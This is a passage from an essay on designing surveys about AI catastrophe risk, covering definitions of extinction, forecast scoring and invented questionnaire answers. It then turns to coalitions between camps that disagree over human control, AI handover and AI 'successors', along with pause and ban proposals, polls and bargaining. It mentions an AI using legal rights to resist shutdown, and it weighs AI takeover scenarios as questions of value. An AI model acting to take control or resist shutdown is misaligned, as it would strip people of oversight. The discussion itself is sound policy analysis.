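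The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a similar definition, which Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute give in a summary of its results. It adds a third way for a creature to qualify, if at least half of an imaginary panel of 100 biology professors from 2022 would identify it as a member of the genus *Homo*. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 people also applied.

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, a market on what experts will one day consider the right estimate of AI risk for 2023, takes a different view of uploads. It counts as humanity any non-biological successors that people voluntarily turned into. The three definitions give different results:

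| Future | Manifold, extinction by 2030 | Tournament | Manifold, experts in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone freely becomes a digital mind | Extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
| 3,000 people survive in a bunker | Not extinct | Extinct | Not extinct |
| People's descendants, still born to mothers, can no longer interbreed with us | Not extinct | Not extinct | Not specified |

The population threshold matters when comparing forecasts. jzima (2017) asked Metaculus users *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which covers any cause, and about 1,800 forecasters put the probability at 1 percent. lbiii (2024) asked *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, which covers AI alone, and 76 forecasters put it at 2 percent. The second figure could be higher because that question also counts outcomes in which a few thousand people survive, or because different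 people answered.

A question writer can avoid choosing one definition of catastrophe by asking about each fact separately. A Metaculus series does this for the world five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a forecast of 2 percent, and *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* has a forecast of 1 percent. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) has a forecast of 8.89 billion, and another question asks how happy people will be. Ruth and Omar could each use the answers they care about. But separate questions don't show which outcomes would occur together, so nobody can learn from this series how happy people would be if AIs were in control.

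Long definitions also discourage respondents. *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires* found that questionnaires with attached information tended to get fewer responses, and that many people gave up during the wordier descriptions of hypothetical cases. It is probably better to state the rule in one sentence, link to the rest of the definition, and then ask about one hard case, such as uploads, to check that respondents understood it.

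### Probabilities for exclusive events

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* summarises a Metaculus series in which a catastrophe is any loss of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. A commenter points out that the questions for different causes overlap, because a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both count.

A question writer can ask which catastrophe will come first, or what state the world will be in on a single date. The second works better when people disagree about values, because the state of the world can include who is alive and who is in control. It leaves out how the world got there, so a writer who wants to distinguish peaceful replacement from killing has to specify which one happened.

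Respondents tend to assign some probability to every category, which can inflate their estimates for unlikely events. To measure this effect, researchers can give a random half of respondents a version that combines two of the events. If the combined event averages 10 percent, but its two parts average 7 percent each in the other half, splitting it added 4 points to the total.

Respondents may also give answers that don't fit together. In a survey of college graduates that Williams describes, the median forecast for the year of human extinction was 2500, and the median for future births was 9 billion. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion people would be born in about 70 years. A commenter guessed that respondents had imagined an extinction scenario and written down its date. An online form can show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise their answers.

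### Asking for verdicts

The survey should then ask respondents to suppose that each event has happened and to score it. The scale needs fixed points, such as 0 for a world with no conscious beings and 100 for the best future the respondent thinks realistic, with negative scores for anything worse than an empty world. Half the respondents can score the events before forecasting them, in case the order affects the answers.

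Some people will hide unpopular values. An engineer who would welcome the peaceful replacement of humans by AI may not want her employer to know. Anonymous online forms help, and so does randomised response, a survey method in which each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" is truthful or came from the coin, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who approve. If 60 percent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent approve.

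The coin makes the estimate less precise: with 200 respondents, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The survey's main purpose is to connect each person's verdict with their forecast, which the coin method can't do, so the method is better used for a side question. If 8 percent approve of replacement when asked directly and the coin method gives an estimate of 20 percent, some people are probably hiding their views, although with 200 respondents chance could explain the gap.

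Asking for both forecasts and verdicts makes a survey longer. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* combines 72 trials of postal surveys and finds that a shorter questionnaire raises the odds of a reply by 58 percent, though results varied a lot between trials. That would raise a 30 percent response rate to about 40 percent.

Length may matter less online. *Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials* reports that asking 23 or 34 questions instead of 10 reduced follow-up by no more than about 2 percent. Those participants had already joined a trial, so they may have been more patient than strangers. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* describes an experiment in which 12 extra easy questions made no significant difference, while 12 extra hard ones, added to an already difficult survey, made another 6 percent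 of people drop out. Dividing 100 percent among possible futures is hard, so a survey should probably ask about four or five events rather than fifteen.

Survey designers can also divide the questions across sessions or respondents. *Methods for improving participation rates in national self-administered web/mail surveys* discusses modular surveys, which people answer in short parts at different times. AI Impacts gives most of its questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents, which keeps the survey short. But if someone gets a forecasting question without the matching verdict question, their answers can't help separate forecasts from verdicts.

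A three-form design avoids this problem. The designer divides the questions into a core block that everyone answers and three other blocks, of which each person gets two. With 300 respondents, 200 answer each of the other blocks. The forecasts and verdicts belong in the core, and questions about careers, policies and timelines can go in the other blocks. Lang, Moore and Grandfield (2020), in *A novel item-allocation procedure for the three-form planned missing data design*, propose assigning questions to blocks at random, which is simpler than balancing them by hand. They have direct evidence that this works only for sets of at least 12 related questions.

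### What forecasting scores can reward

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 30 percent gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. Ruth and Omar make the same forecast about replacement, so they get the same penalty. Neither can be scored for calling replacement a catastrophe or a success, because no observation could determine whether the result is 1 or 0.

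A forecasting contest can reward people for predicting verdicts only by treating them as events and asking what somebody will say. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* resolves according to the median answer in a future AI Impacts survey. A trader wins by predicting how AI researchers will answer, even if their verdicts are foolish. On another copy of the Manifold page, a commenter asked which of the survey's questions counted, since their medians had differed.

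The market for 2100 also depends on people's judgments. Its creator plans to poll philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and superintelligences about how likely it had been that AI would cause extinction or "a fate worse than extinction". If everyone had become a digital mind by then, digital minds would judge whether that change was worse than extinction.

Extinction itself is a factual matter, but nobody would be left to collect the reward for predicting it. Suppose a forecaster's true estimate is r and she reports p. Her expected Brier penalty is

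r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²,

which is lowest when p equals r, so honesty is her best policy. But if the event is extinction, she will never experience the first part of the penalty. She only has to worry about (1 − r)p², which is lowest when p is zero.

A Metaculus user made much the same point, half in jest, about the question on extinction by 2100. A commenter replied in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* that the reward is too small to tempt anyone. The commenter estimated a 6 percent chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100, a 1 percent chance that the user is still alive and a 15 percent chance that the user still cares, or about 1 in 10,000 for all three. Even a slight wish to be accurate should then matter more than the points. The commenter accepted that the temptation might be real for questions with closer deadlines.

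Markets have a more serious problem, because people who bet on extinction normally can't collect if they are right, however likely extinction is. People who bet on survival have to wait years for a return they could beat elsewhere. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concludes that such prices behave more like opinion polls. Uploading is an exception, because it would count as extinction in Manifold's 2030 market but uploaded traders could still collect. Traders therefore have more reason to bet on a peaceful upload than on a massacre, even if they think the massacre is more likely.

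Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying people before anyone knows the result. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. It then pays all but a few participants according to how close they were to the final forecast, whose author has seen all the earlier ones. If someone forecast p and the final forecast is q, the payment depends on

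q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest when p equals q. If the final forecast is 20 percent, this is −0.50 for someone who also said 20 percent and −0.93 for someone who said 1 percent. Pretending that extinction is almost impossible now has a cost. But the market rewards agreement with a well-informed person, so it can't correct a mistake that every participant shares. It would also be a poor way to collect verdicts, because it would pay Omar to guess what the last participant valued instead of reporting his own values.

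### A questionnaire with six items

In the questionnaire below, respondents assume that no disaster unrelated to AI kills most people before 2100. "People" means biological humans, and AIs are "in control" if they could kill everyone and nobody could stop them.

1. What is your p(doom) from AI by 2100, using your own meaning of "doom"?
2. Divide 100 percent among four possible states of the world on January 1, 2100:
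   - A: at least 5,000 people are alive, and AIs aren't in control.
   - B: at least 5,000 people are alive, and AIs are in control.
   - C: fewer than 5,000 people are alive, and some AIs or other digital minds are conscious.
   - D: fewer than 5,000 people are alive, and no digital mind is conscious.
3. How good would each state be, if 0 is a world with no conscious beings and 100 is the best future you think realistic?
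4. Which of the four would you call a catastrophe?
5. If everyone freely became a digital mind, would humanity have died out?
6. What did you count as doom in the first question?

Four invented respondents give these answers:

| Item | Nadia | Felix | Mei | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. p(doom) | 50% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 2. Probabilities of A, B, C, D | 50, 20, 20, 10 | 50, 20, 20, 10 | 20, 60, 10, 10 | 80, 10, 5, 5 |
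| 3. Scores for A, B, C, D | 80, 30, 10, 0 | 80, 75, 80, 0 | 70, 70, 15, 0 | 90, 10, 5, 0 |
| 4. Catastrophes | B, C, D | D | C, D | B, C, D |
| 5. Uploading ends humanity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 6. Meaning of doom | Losing control | Nobody left to enjoy anything | People wiped out | Losing control |

Nadia and Felix give identical forecasts on the second item, and their answers to the third and fourth show that they disagree about AI rule and conscious successors. The first item alone would make Nadia seem five times as worried as Felix about what AI will do. Mei and Victor seem to agree because both answer 20 percent, but Mei thinks AI control with survivors is six times as likely as Victor does, and only Victor counts that outcome as doom.

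Mei's answers also show a weakness in the questionnaire. A world of people who freely uploaded their minds falls under C, which she calls a catastrophe, but she says humanity would have survived. A follow-up should split C to separate digital minds that began as people from AIs.

The average p(doom) is 25 percent. A more useful report would start with the average forecasts, which are 50 percent for A, 27.5 for B, 13.75 for C and 8.75 for D. Applying each respondent's verdicts to these averages gives a risk of 50 percent for both Nadia and Victor, 22.5 percent for Mei and about 9 percent for Felix.

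Reporting by scorer can make respondents identifiable in a small survey. If only three of 59 respondents welcome replacement, colleagues may be able to guess who they are, and an average over three people would be unreliable. Researchers can instead apply a few standard sets of verdicts to the whole group's average forecast, which doesn't identify anyone.

### Signs of a mixed survey

Comments that redefine the question are the easiest sign of ambiguous wording to spot in a finished survey. If respondents explain what they left out of "disempowerment", as some summit attendees did, researchers can ask them for a second number that includes it. The difference between the two numbers comes from how respondents read the word, and not necessarily from their values.

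A synonym can have the same effect. Suppose half the respondents read "AIs take over" and half read "AIs take charge", with the same definition below each. If their answers differ, the tone of the words has probably affected them. With 200 people in each half, the share who give a probability of at least 10 percent must differ by about 10 percentage points between the halves before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Comparing medians works poorly because people tend to choose round numbers. "Take over" may also suggest violence, which would change the forecast itself, so a third group should see only the definition.

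The summit answers were most common between 20 and 29 percent, with a smaller cluster at 50 percent and above, including nine people at 70 percent or more. Two peaks like these may mean that two groups judge the same outcomes differently, expect different events, or both. If a survey asks about events separately, researchers can check whether the event forecasts also have two peaks. If they have only one, and people within each p(doom) peak judge outcomes similarly, the groups probably differ in their values.

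The evidence is harder to interpret if the two groups' event forecasts also differ. People with similar ethics may read the same authors, and someone who would hate an outcome may look harder for signs that it is coming. In that case, comparing forecasts only among people who gave the same verdicts shows how much they still disagree about what will happen.

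## Working together despite different values

Ruth and Omar disagree about whether replacement by conscious AIs would be a catastrophe, but they could still campaign for the same law. A law makes some futures more likely and others less likely. Its benefit to a scorer is

Δp₁v₁ + Δp₂v₂ + …

where Δp is the change in a future's probability and v is how much the scorer values that future. Two people should both support the law if its benefit to each of them exceeds its cost, however different their values are.

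Suppose a ban on superintelligence would make lasting human control 30 percentage points more likely, replacement by conscious AIs 20 points less likely, and replacement by machines that feel nothing 10 points less likely. Ruth values these futures at 100, 10 and 0 respectively, so the ban is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 28 to her. Omar values them at 80, 100 and 0, so it is worth 0.3 × 80 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 to him. He should still vote for the ban if its drawbacks are small, but he should oppose it if conscious AIs account for more than 80 percent of the replacement it prevents. Whether Ruth and Omar are allies can therefore depend on how likely the AIs are to be conscious, even if they agree on that likelihood.

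People can also want the same policy for incompatible purposes. Lena might support a pause so that people can learn how to stay in control, while Omar might support it so that researchers can learn which AIs are conscious. They may stop working together once the research is done.

### Four camps and five measures

Lena is in the camp that wants to keep humans in charge, and Omar and Faggella are in the one that accepts worthy successors. A third camp would accept a handover to aligned AIs, and a fourth wants to let humans become digital by uploading their minds or merging with machines.

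In the table, a pause is a temporary halt to building more capable AI, and a ban is a lasting prohibition on superintelligence. Welfare protection means rules against mistreating AIs that may be conscious. The entries are inferences from what each camp wants, not survey results.

| Measure | Keep humans in charge | Accept handover | Accept worthy successors | Let humans become digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
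| Alignment research | Support, above all for AIs that people can correct | Strong support, since a good handover depends on it | Support for giving AIs good characters, opposition to making them obey | Support, since aligned AI could help develop uploading |
| Pause | Support | Support if rivals pause too | Support if it helps to identify worthy AIs | Divided, since some would die before uploading arrives |
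| Ban on superintelligence | Support | Opposition once aligned AI is possible | Opposition, unless the likely successors are unworthy | Opposition, unless uploading can arrive without it |
| Protection for AI welfare | Divided | Support if it doesn't make AI less safe | Strong support | Strong support, at least for uploads |
| Legal duty to keep humans in control | Strong support | Support until handover | Support at most until a worthy AI exists | Support if uploads count as human |

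Alignment research has the widest support, although the camps would spend its funding differently. Lena wants AIs that accept correction and shutdown. Someone who accepts handing control to AIs wants that too, in case the first attempts go wrong, but may see no point in continuing this work once an AI seems good enough to govern.

Much of the disagreement over the other measures is about how long they should last. Every camp can find a reason to back a five-year pause, but three of the four have a reason to oppose a permanent ban.

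People who want humans in charge disagree about AI welfare. Some fear that an AI with legal rights could use those rights to resist shutdown, and others don't want anyone to torment a conscious machine, whoever is in control. Both groups could agree not to build conscious machines yet. Bradley and Saad, who worry about wronging AIs, also want to delay building them. Faggella's camp would object because it wants AIs to be conscious.

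The legal duty to keep humans in control divides people most sharply. Lena sees it as protection against the worst futures, but Faggella thinks it would eventually forbid the best one. For people who hope to upload their minds, the duty's merits depend on how the law defines "human". If the law didn't count uploads as human, it could place them permanently under the control of people who had kept their bodies.

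### Two declarations and a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among its backers. They wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that people would develop it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signatories at over 50,000.

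*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects comments from supporters of the proposal, some of whom plainly hope for different outcomes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described what researchers must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". Bengio treats safety requirements as steps toward superintelligence, whereas Moore would still object on moral grounds after scientists had met them. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, said the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

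The word "until" makes this alliance possible. Someone who accepts handover could sign too, because the conditions cover how people develop superintelligence and don't stop voters from giving it power afterwards. The signatories would probably split if scientists ever reached the required consensus, but they have good reason to work together before then.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March 2026. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that religious groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners drafted the declaration's 33 principles in several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 313 organisations and 908 individual signatories, including Bengio, Bannon and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

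The declaration keeps the conditional prohibition on superintelligence but excludes more people. Its preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". A woman who fears uncontrolled AI and hopes to upload her mind could have signed the 2025 statement, but the word "altering" makes the declaration hard for her to sign. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a supporter, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of pursuing a "transhumanist project". The declaration's principles also oppose legal personhood for AI and any design that would make an AI deserve it, so supporters of worthy successors would have to give up their central aim to sign.

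The principles are less clear about handover. One is that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", and another is that human agency should not be irreversibly limited. A signatory could arguably accept the Charter, the imagined AI government that people can vote out every twenty years, but not the Gift, which nobody can end.

A signature on the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is weak evidence of what the signatory thinks about any one of its 33 principles, because signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the list. That is sensible for a list this long. If each signatory had a 98 percent chance of agreeing with each principle, independently of the others, only about half would agree with all 33. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, added its own statement, which focuses on work and rejects the idea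 that AI adoption is inevitable.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. *Reason* magazine, which argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, reported that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban and the pause attract different camps. Someone who accepts handing control to AI might support the pause but oppose the ban, unless the ban would end once aligned AI became possible.

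Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs, a priority for the next Congress. This ban could attract people on both sides of the handover dispute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei thinks the process may need limits, and that Meta's Alexandr Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling an unrestrained version. The Pro-Human signatories also oppose AIs that improve themselves autonomously. Uncontrolled self-improvement threatens nearly everyone's plans, since even people who want AI successors may not get the ones they want. The exceptions include the biologist at Faggella's symposium who wanted to take AI "off the leash". Amodei's view that limits may be needed also falls well short of support for Casar's ban.

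Brad Carson's exchange with the audience at that symposium is a harder case for cooperation. He wanted AI to remain a tool, so he and much of the audience would be opponents on a ban or a legal duty to keep humans in control. But they could jointly fund research into which AIs are conscious and oppose handing the world to a machine that feels nothing. He might find closer partners among the transhumanists there, who at least want humanity to continue in some form.

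### Public opinion on survival, replacement and AI rule

The American public seems closest to the camp that wants humans in charge, although the size of the majority depends on the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the threat to survival. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) covers voters' views of the declaration's principles. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) describes a Blue Rose Research survey about futures that AI companies present as success.

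| Poll | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune, October 2026 | US adults | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 80% "extremely" or "very" |
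| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters, online | Should AI stay under human control, or have more independence for speed and scale? | 77% to 11% for control |
| The same | The same | Should superintelligence be illegal until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable, with strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| Blue Rose, in Teslo, November 2026 | Just over 2,000 US adults | Views of living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
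| The same | The same | Should humans make all major decisions? | 68% want this |
| The same | The same | Should AI have legal rights? | 72% oppose them |

Someone can put the risk of extinction at 1 percent and still be very concerned, so the first result doesn't mean that 73 percent of Americans expect extinction. They may not be thinking of AI takeover either, because 52 percent in the same poll worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents.

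None of these polls covers replacement by successors whom the respondent might value. The closest question comes from the Future of Life Institute, which offered voters two visions. In one, AI serves people "and does not replace them", humans stay in charge, privacy rights are strong and companies answer for the harm they do. In the other, progress is fast and rules are light. Voters preferred the first by 80 percent to 10. But a voter could have chosen it for the privacy rights alone, and many people probably took "replace" to mean losing their jobs, so the result doesn't show how many would mind if conscious AIs peacefully took over from humanity.

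The Blue Rose survey is more useful on AI rule because it concerns futures in which the technology works. Teslo concludes that the public is rejecting "AI gone right", and that avoiding extinction is not enough to make a future desirable. A clear majority, 59 percent, rejected "a world run by superintelligent AI", but up to 41 percent would accept one or aren't sure. Some who rejected it might think differently about an AI government that people had voted for and could dismiss.

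Support for a pause varies more with the wording. In the Blue Rose survey, 58 percent would press a button to stop AI from advancing. When Quinnipiac University offered several options, only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Offering a neutral option also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 37 percent chose the middle answer in a recent Pew survey.

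Campaigners can exaggerate such figures. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll found that 5 percent of Americans supported unregulated development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that 95 percent didn't want a race to superintelligence. But that 95 percent can include people with no opinion. A better measure of support for his position is the 64 percent in the same poll who thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) similarly reports that in October 2026 over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

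### Disclosure without loyalty tests

Suppose Lena gives money to a group that promises safe superintelligence, and the group's idea of success is a wise AI that governs forever. Her donation may help bring about a future she considers a catastrophe. She might still donate if she thinks the group's work on preventing extinction matters more, but she can't make that choice without knowing what the group wants.

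Voters have an even stronger claim to know, because companies and advisers can change their lives without asking them. They can hardly consent to a plan if the people behind it discuss the ending only in private. The Vox reporter could attend the New York symposium only if she named no one but the keynote speakers. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape US AI policy. Williams says handover is mainstream among effective altruists but extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei has said that AI should answer to democratic processes, but Lovely (2026) replies in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted to replace human work with machines.

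A group could meet this demand by publishing its verdict on each of the seven test outcomes and the point at which it would stop supporting a shared measure. For example, a member of the coalition behind the 2025 statement might announce that it would campaign for superintelligence as soon as scientists agreed it was safe, so that its allies could plan for that change. Private individuals have a better case for keeping quiet. A junior engineer with unusual opinions about the year 3000 has little power over anyone, and if employers punished such opinions, people would stop discussing them.

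A loyalty test goes further than disclosure by requiring people to swear that they want humans in charge forever before anyone will work with them. One problem is that it rewards lying. A successionist who admits his views has to leave, while one who hides them can stay, so the group ends up knowing less about its members than before.

The slogans in such a test are also a poor guide to conduct. Amodei makes the same complaint about his rivals' talk of human control. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but customers can judge the complaint by comparing the products.

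A single question also wouldn't catch every view that a coalition might object to. Torres reports that Sam Altman, who publicly opposes handing control to AI, has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised. He would pass a test about AI rule, though he might fail one about remaining biological. Torres thinks the label "successionist" makes such people easy to miss. A coalition that tried to exclude everyone whose vision of the future seemed suspect would need so many questions that hardly anyone would be left to support the pause.

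It is usually enough to ask allies to keep a specific promise, such as supporting a particular bill until it passes. There is more reason to ask about their ultimate aims when one person could end human control. For example, a government choosing who can disable a superintelligence's off-switch should want to know whether a candidate thinks the machine deserves to be free.

### Large and small coalitions

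In November 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warned that the groups who trust one another with AI were getting smaller. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) was a reply to Scott Alexander's criticism of a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under SURA, people who think their AI company is endangering the world leave it and warn everyone else.

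Alexander wanted to keep open a fallback he calls Plan C, in which the companies most concerned about alignment extend their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, these companies pause together and work on making one system as safe as possible, then release it just before their less careful rivals catch up.

Buterin thinks this is the reasoning of a small coalition, whose members believe they are the good guys and must win before the bad guys do. A large coalition instead looks for rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them. He recalls that Alexander once defended reasoned debate on these grounds, since violence works as well for bad causes as for good ones. He also raises the possibility that the typical conflict is between two sides that both have good reason to think they are right, in which case a side that shows no mercy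 may destroy something as valuable as what it is defending.

Plan C requires somebody to decide what "safe" and "aligned" mean for everyone, but Ruth, Omar and Lena have different ideas of success and would give different instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin also thinks the pressure to keep a lead rewards secrecy and ever narrower definitions of who belongs in the trusted coalition. If several groups adopted the plan, each could treat the others as the danger.

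Overconfidence about winning could stop companies from agreeing to pause. Suppose three companies each score their own victory at 80, a rival's at 40 and a joint pause at 70. A company should prefer racing only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 75 percent, because 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. At most one company can have a chance that high, but all three may believe they do, in which case none of them will pause.

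Alexander is open to broad agreement. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most alignment-minded companies. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear. The dispute is mainly about what a careful company should do when others won't agree. Buterin has a strong case against preparing for that situation by racing, since racing makes agreement less likely. His case is weaker if agreement is out of reach, because a large coalition that forms too late can't protect anyone. He claims only medium confidence himself.

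### Bargaining between camps

Camps with different values can sometimes divide the future instead of fighting over it. Suppose one camp values a safe solar system under human control at 90 and a whole universe under human control at 100. Another camp cares only about how many galaxies conscious AIs fill, and values filling all of them at 100. If the camps compete with even odds and the loser gets nothing, each can expect 50 on average. If humans keep the solar system and the AIs take the other galaxies, the first camp gets 90 and the second gets almost 100.

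Such a large gain is possible because the camps want different things. If two camps both want as many galaxies as possible, half the galaxies for certain is worth the same to them as an even chance of all, so an even split only saves them what they would lose by fighting. Some values can't be satisfied by dividing up the galaxies. A person who thinks building superintelligent machines is immoral won't approve of them just because they are far away, and someone who wants above all to prevent suffering will care what happens in every galaxy. Also, if stronger camps get larger shares, every camp has a reason to gain power before the talks begin.

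Voting on the shares may not produce a stable result either. Imagine three camps dividing 100 units by majority vote. The handover camp and the successor camp agree to take 50 each, leaving nothing for the camp that wants humans in charge. The excluded camp then offers the successor camp 60 and keeps 40. The handover camp responds by offering the humans-in-charge camp 50, and the offers can continue indefinitely. Buterin (2020) discusses this instability in *Coordination, good and bad* and warns that partial coordination lets small groups benefit themselves while harming the public. An example would be a treaty between two AI companies to share the galaxies without consulting the rest of humanity.

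Keeping options open is easier to agree on. The camps could permit reversible AI research and postpone anything irreversible, such as creating an AI that nobody can switch off. Everyone who is unsure about the facts or their own values can gain from learning more. But delay favors some camps over others. Humans remain in charge in the meantime, which suits Lena, while people who hoped to upload their minds die before they can. The other camps may reasonably ask for a date or a test that will end the wait.

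Requiring broad consent before irreversible steps would protect people who are not part of the negotiations. The 2025 statement's "strong public buy-in" is a version of this requirement with no numerical threshold. Anyone drafting a specific rule would have to decide how large a majority is needed, whether every country must reach it, and who can vote. Uploads make the last question difficult, because a digital voter could make a million copies of herself before the vote. The rule would also have to cover the cumulative loss of control as well as each decision, because people can lose control through a series of small steps, each of which they accepted.

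All three kinds of bargain may fail if one camp can act alone. Suppose a deal is worth 60 to a company. If the company breaks the deal, it has an 80 percent chance of building an AI that gives it a future worth 80, and otherwise gets nothing. Breaking the deal is then worth 64 on average, so the company has a reason to do it. If inspectors reduce its chance of success to 70 percent, breaking the deal is worth only 56. Offering the company a larger share could also persuade it to keep the deal, but another camp would have to accept less.

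More companies make the problem worse. If ten companies could each build superintelligence and each had an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that at least one did would be 40 percent. Once somebody has an AI that no army can resist, inspectors can't enforce any term that the AI or its owner doesn't want to honour. Torres's worry that posthumans would see no reason to keep humans around then applies, even if they had signed a treaty promising us the solar system.

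A company can also help by pausing alone. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company pause its work on more capable AI, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. He argues that getting companies to promise a joint pause isn't necessarily easier, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions. A company can begin Irving's pause without settling what the future is for, so Lena, Omar and the woman who wants to upload her mind could all work there, at least until the company had to decide whether to resume.
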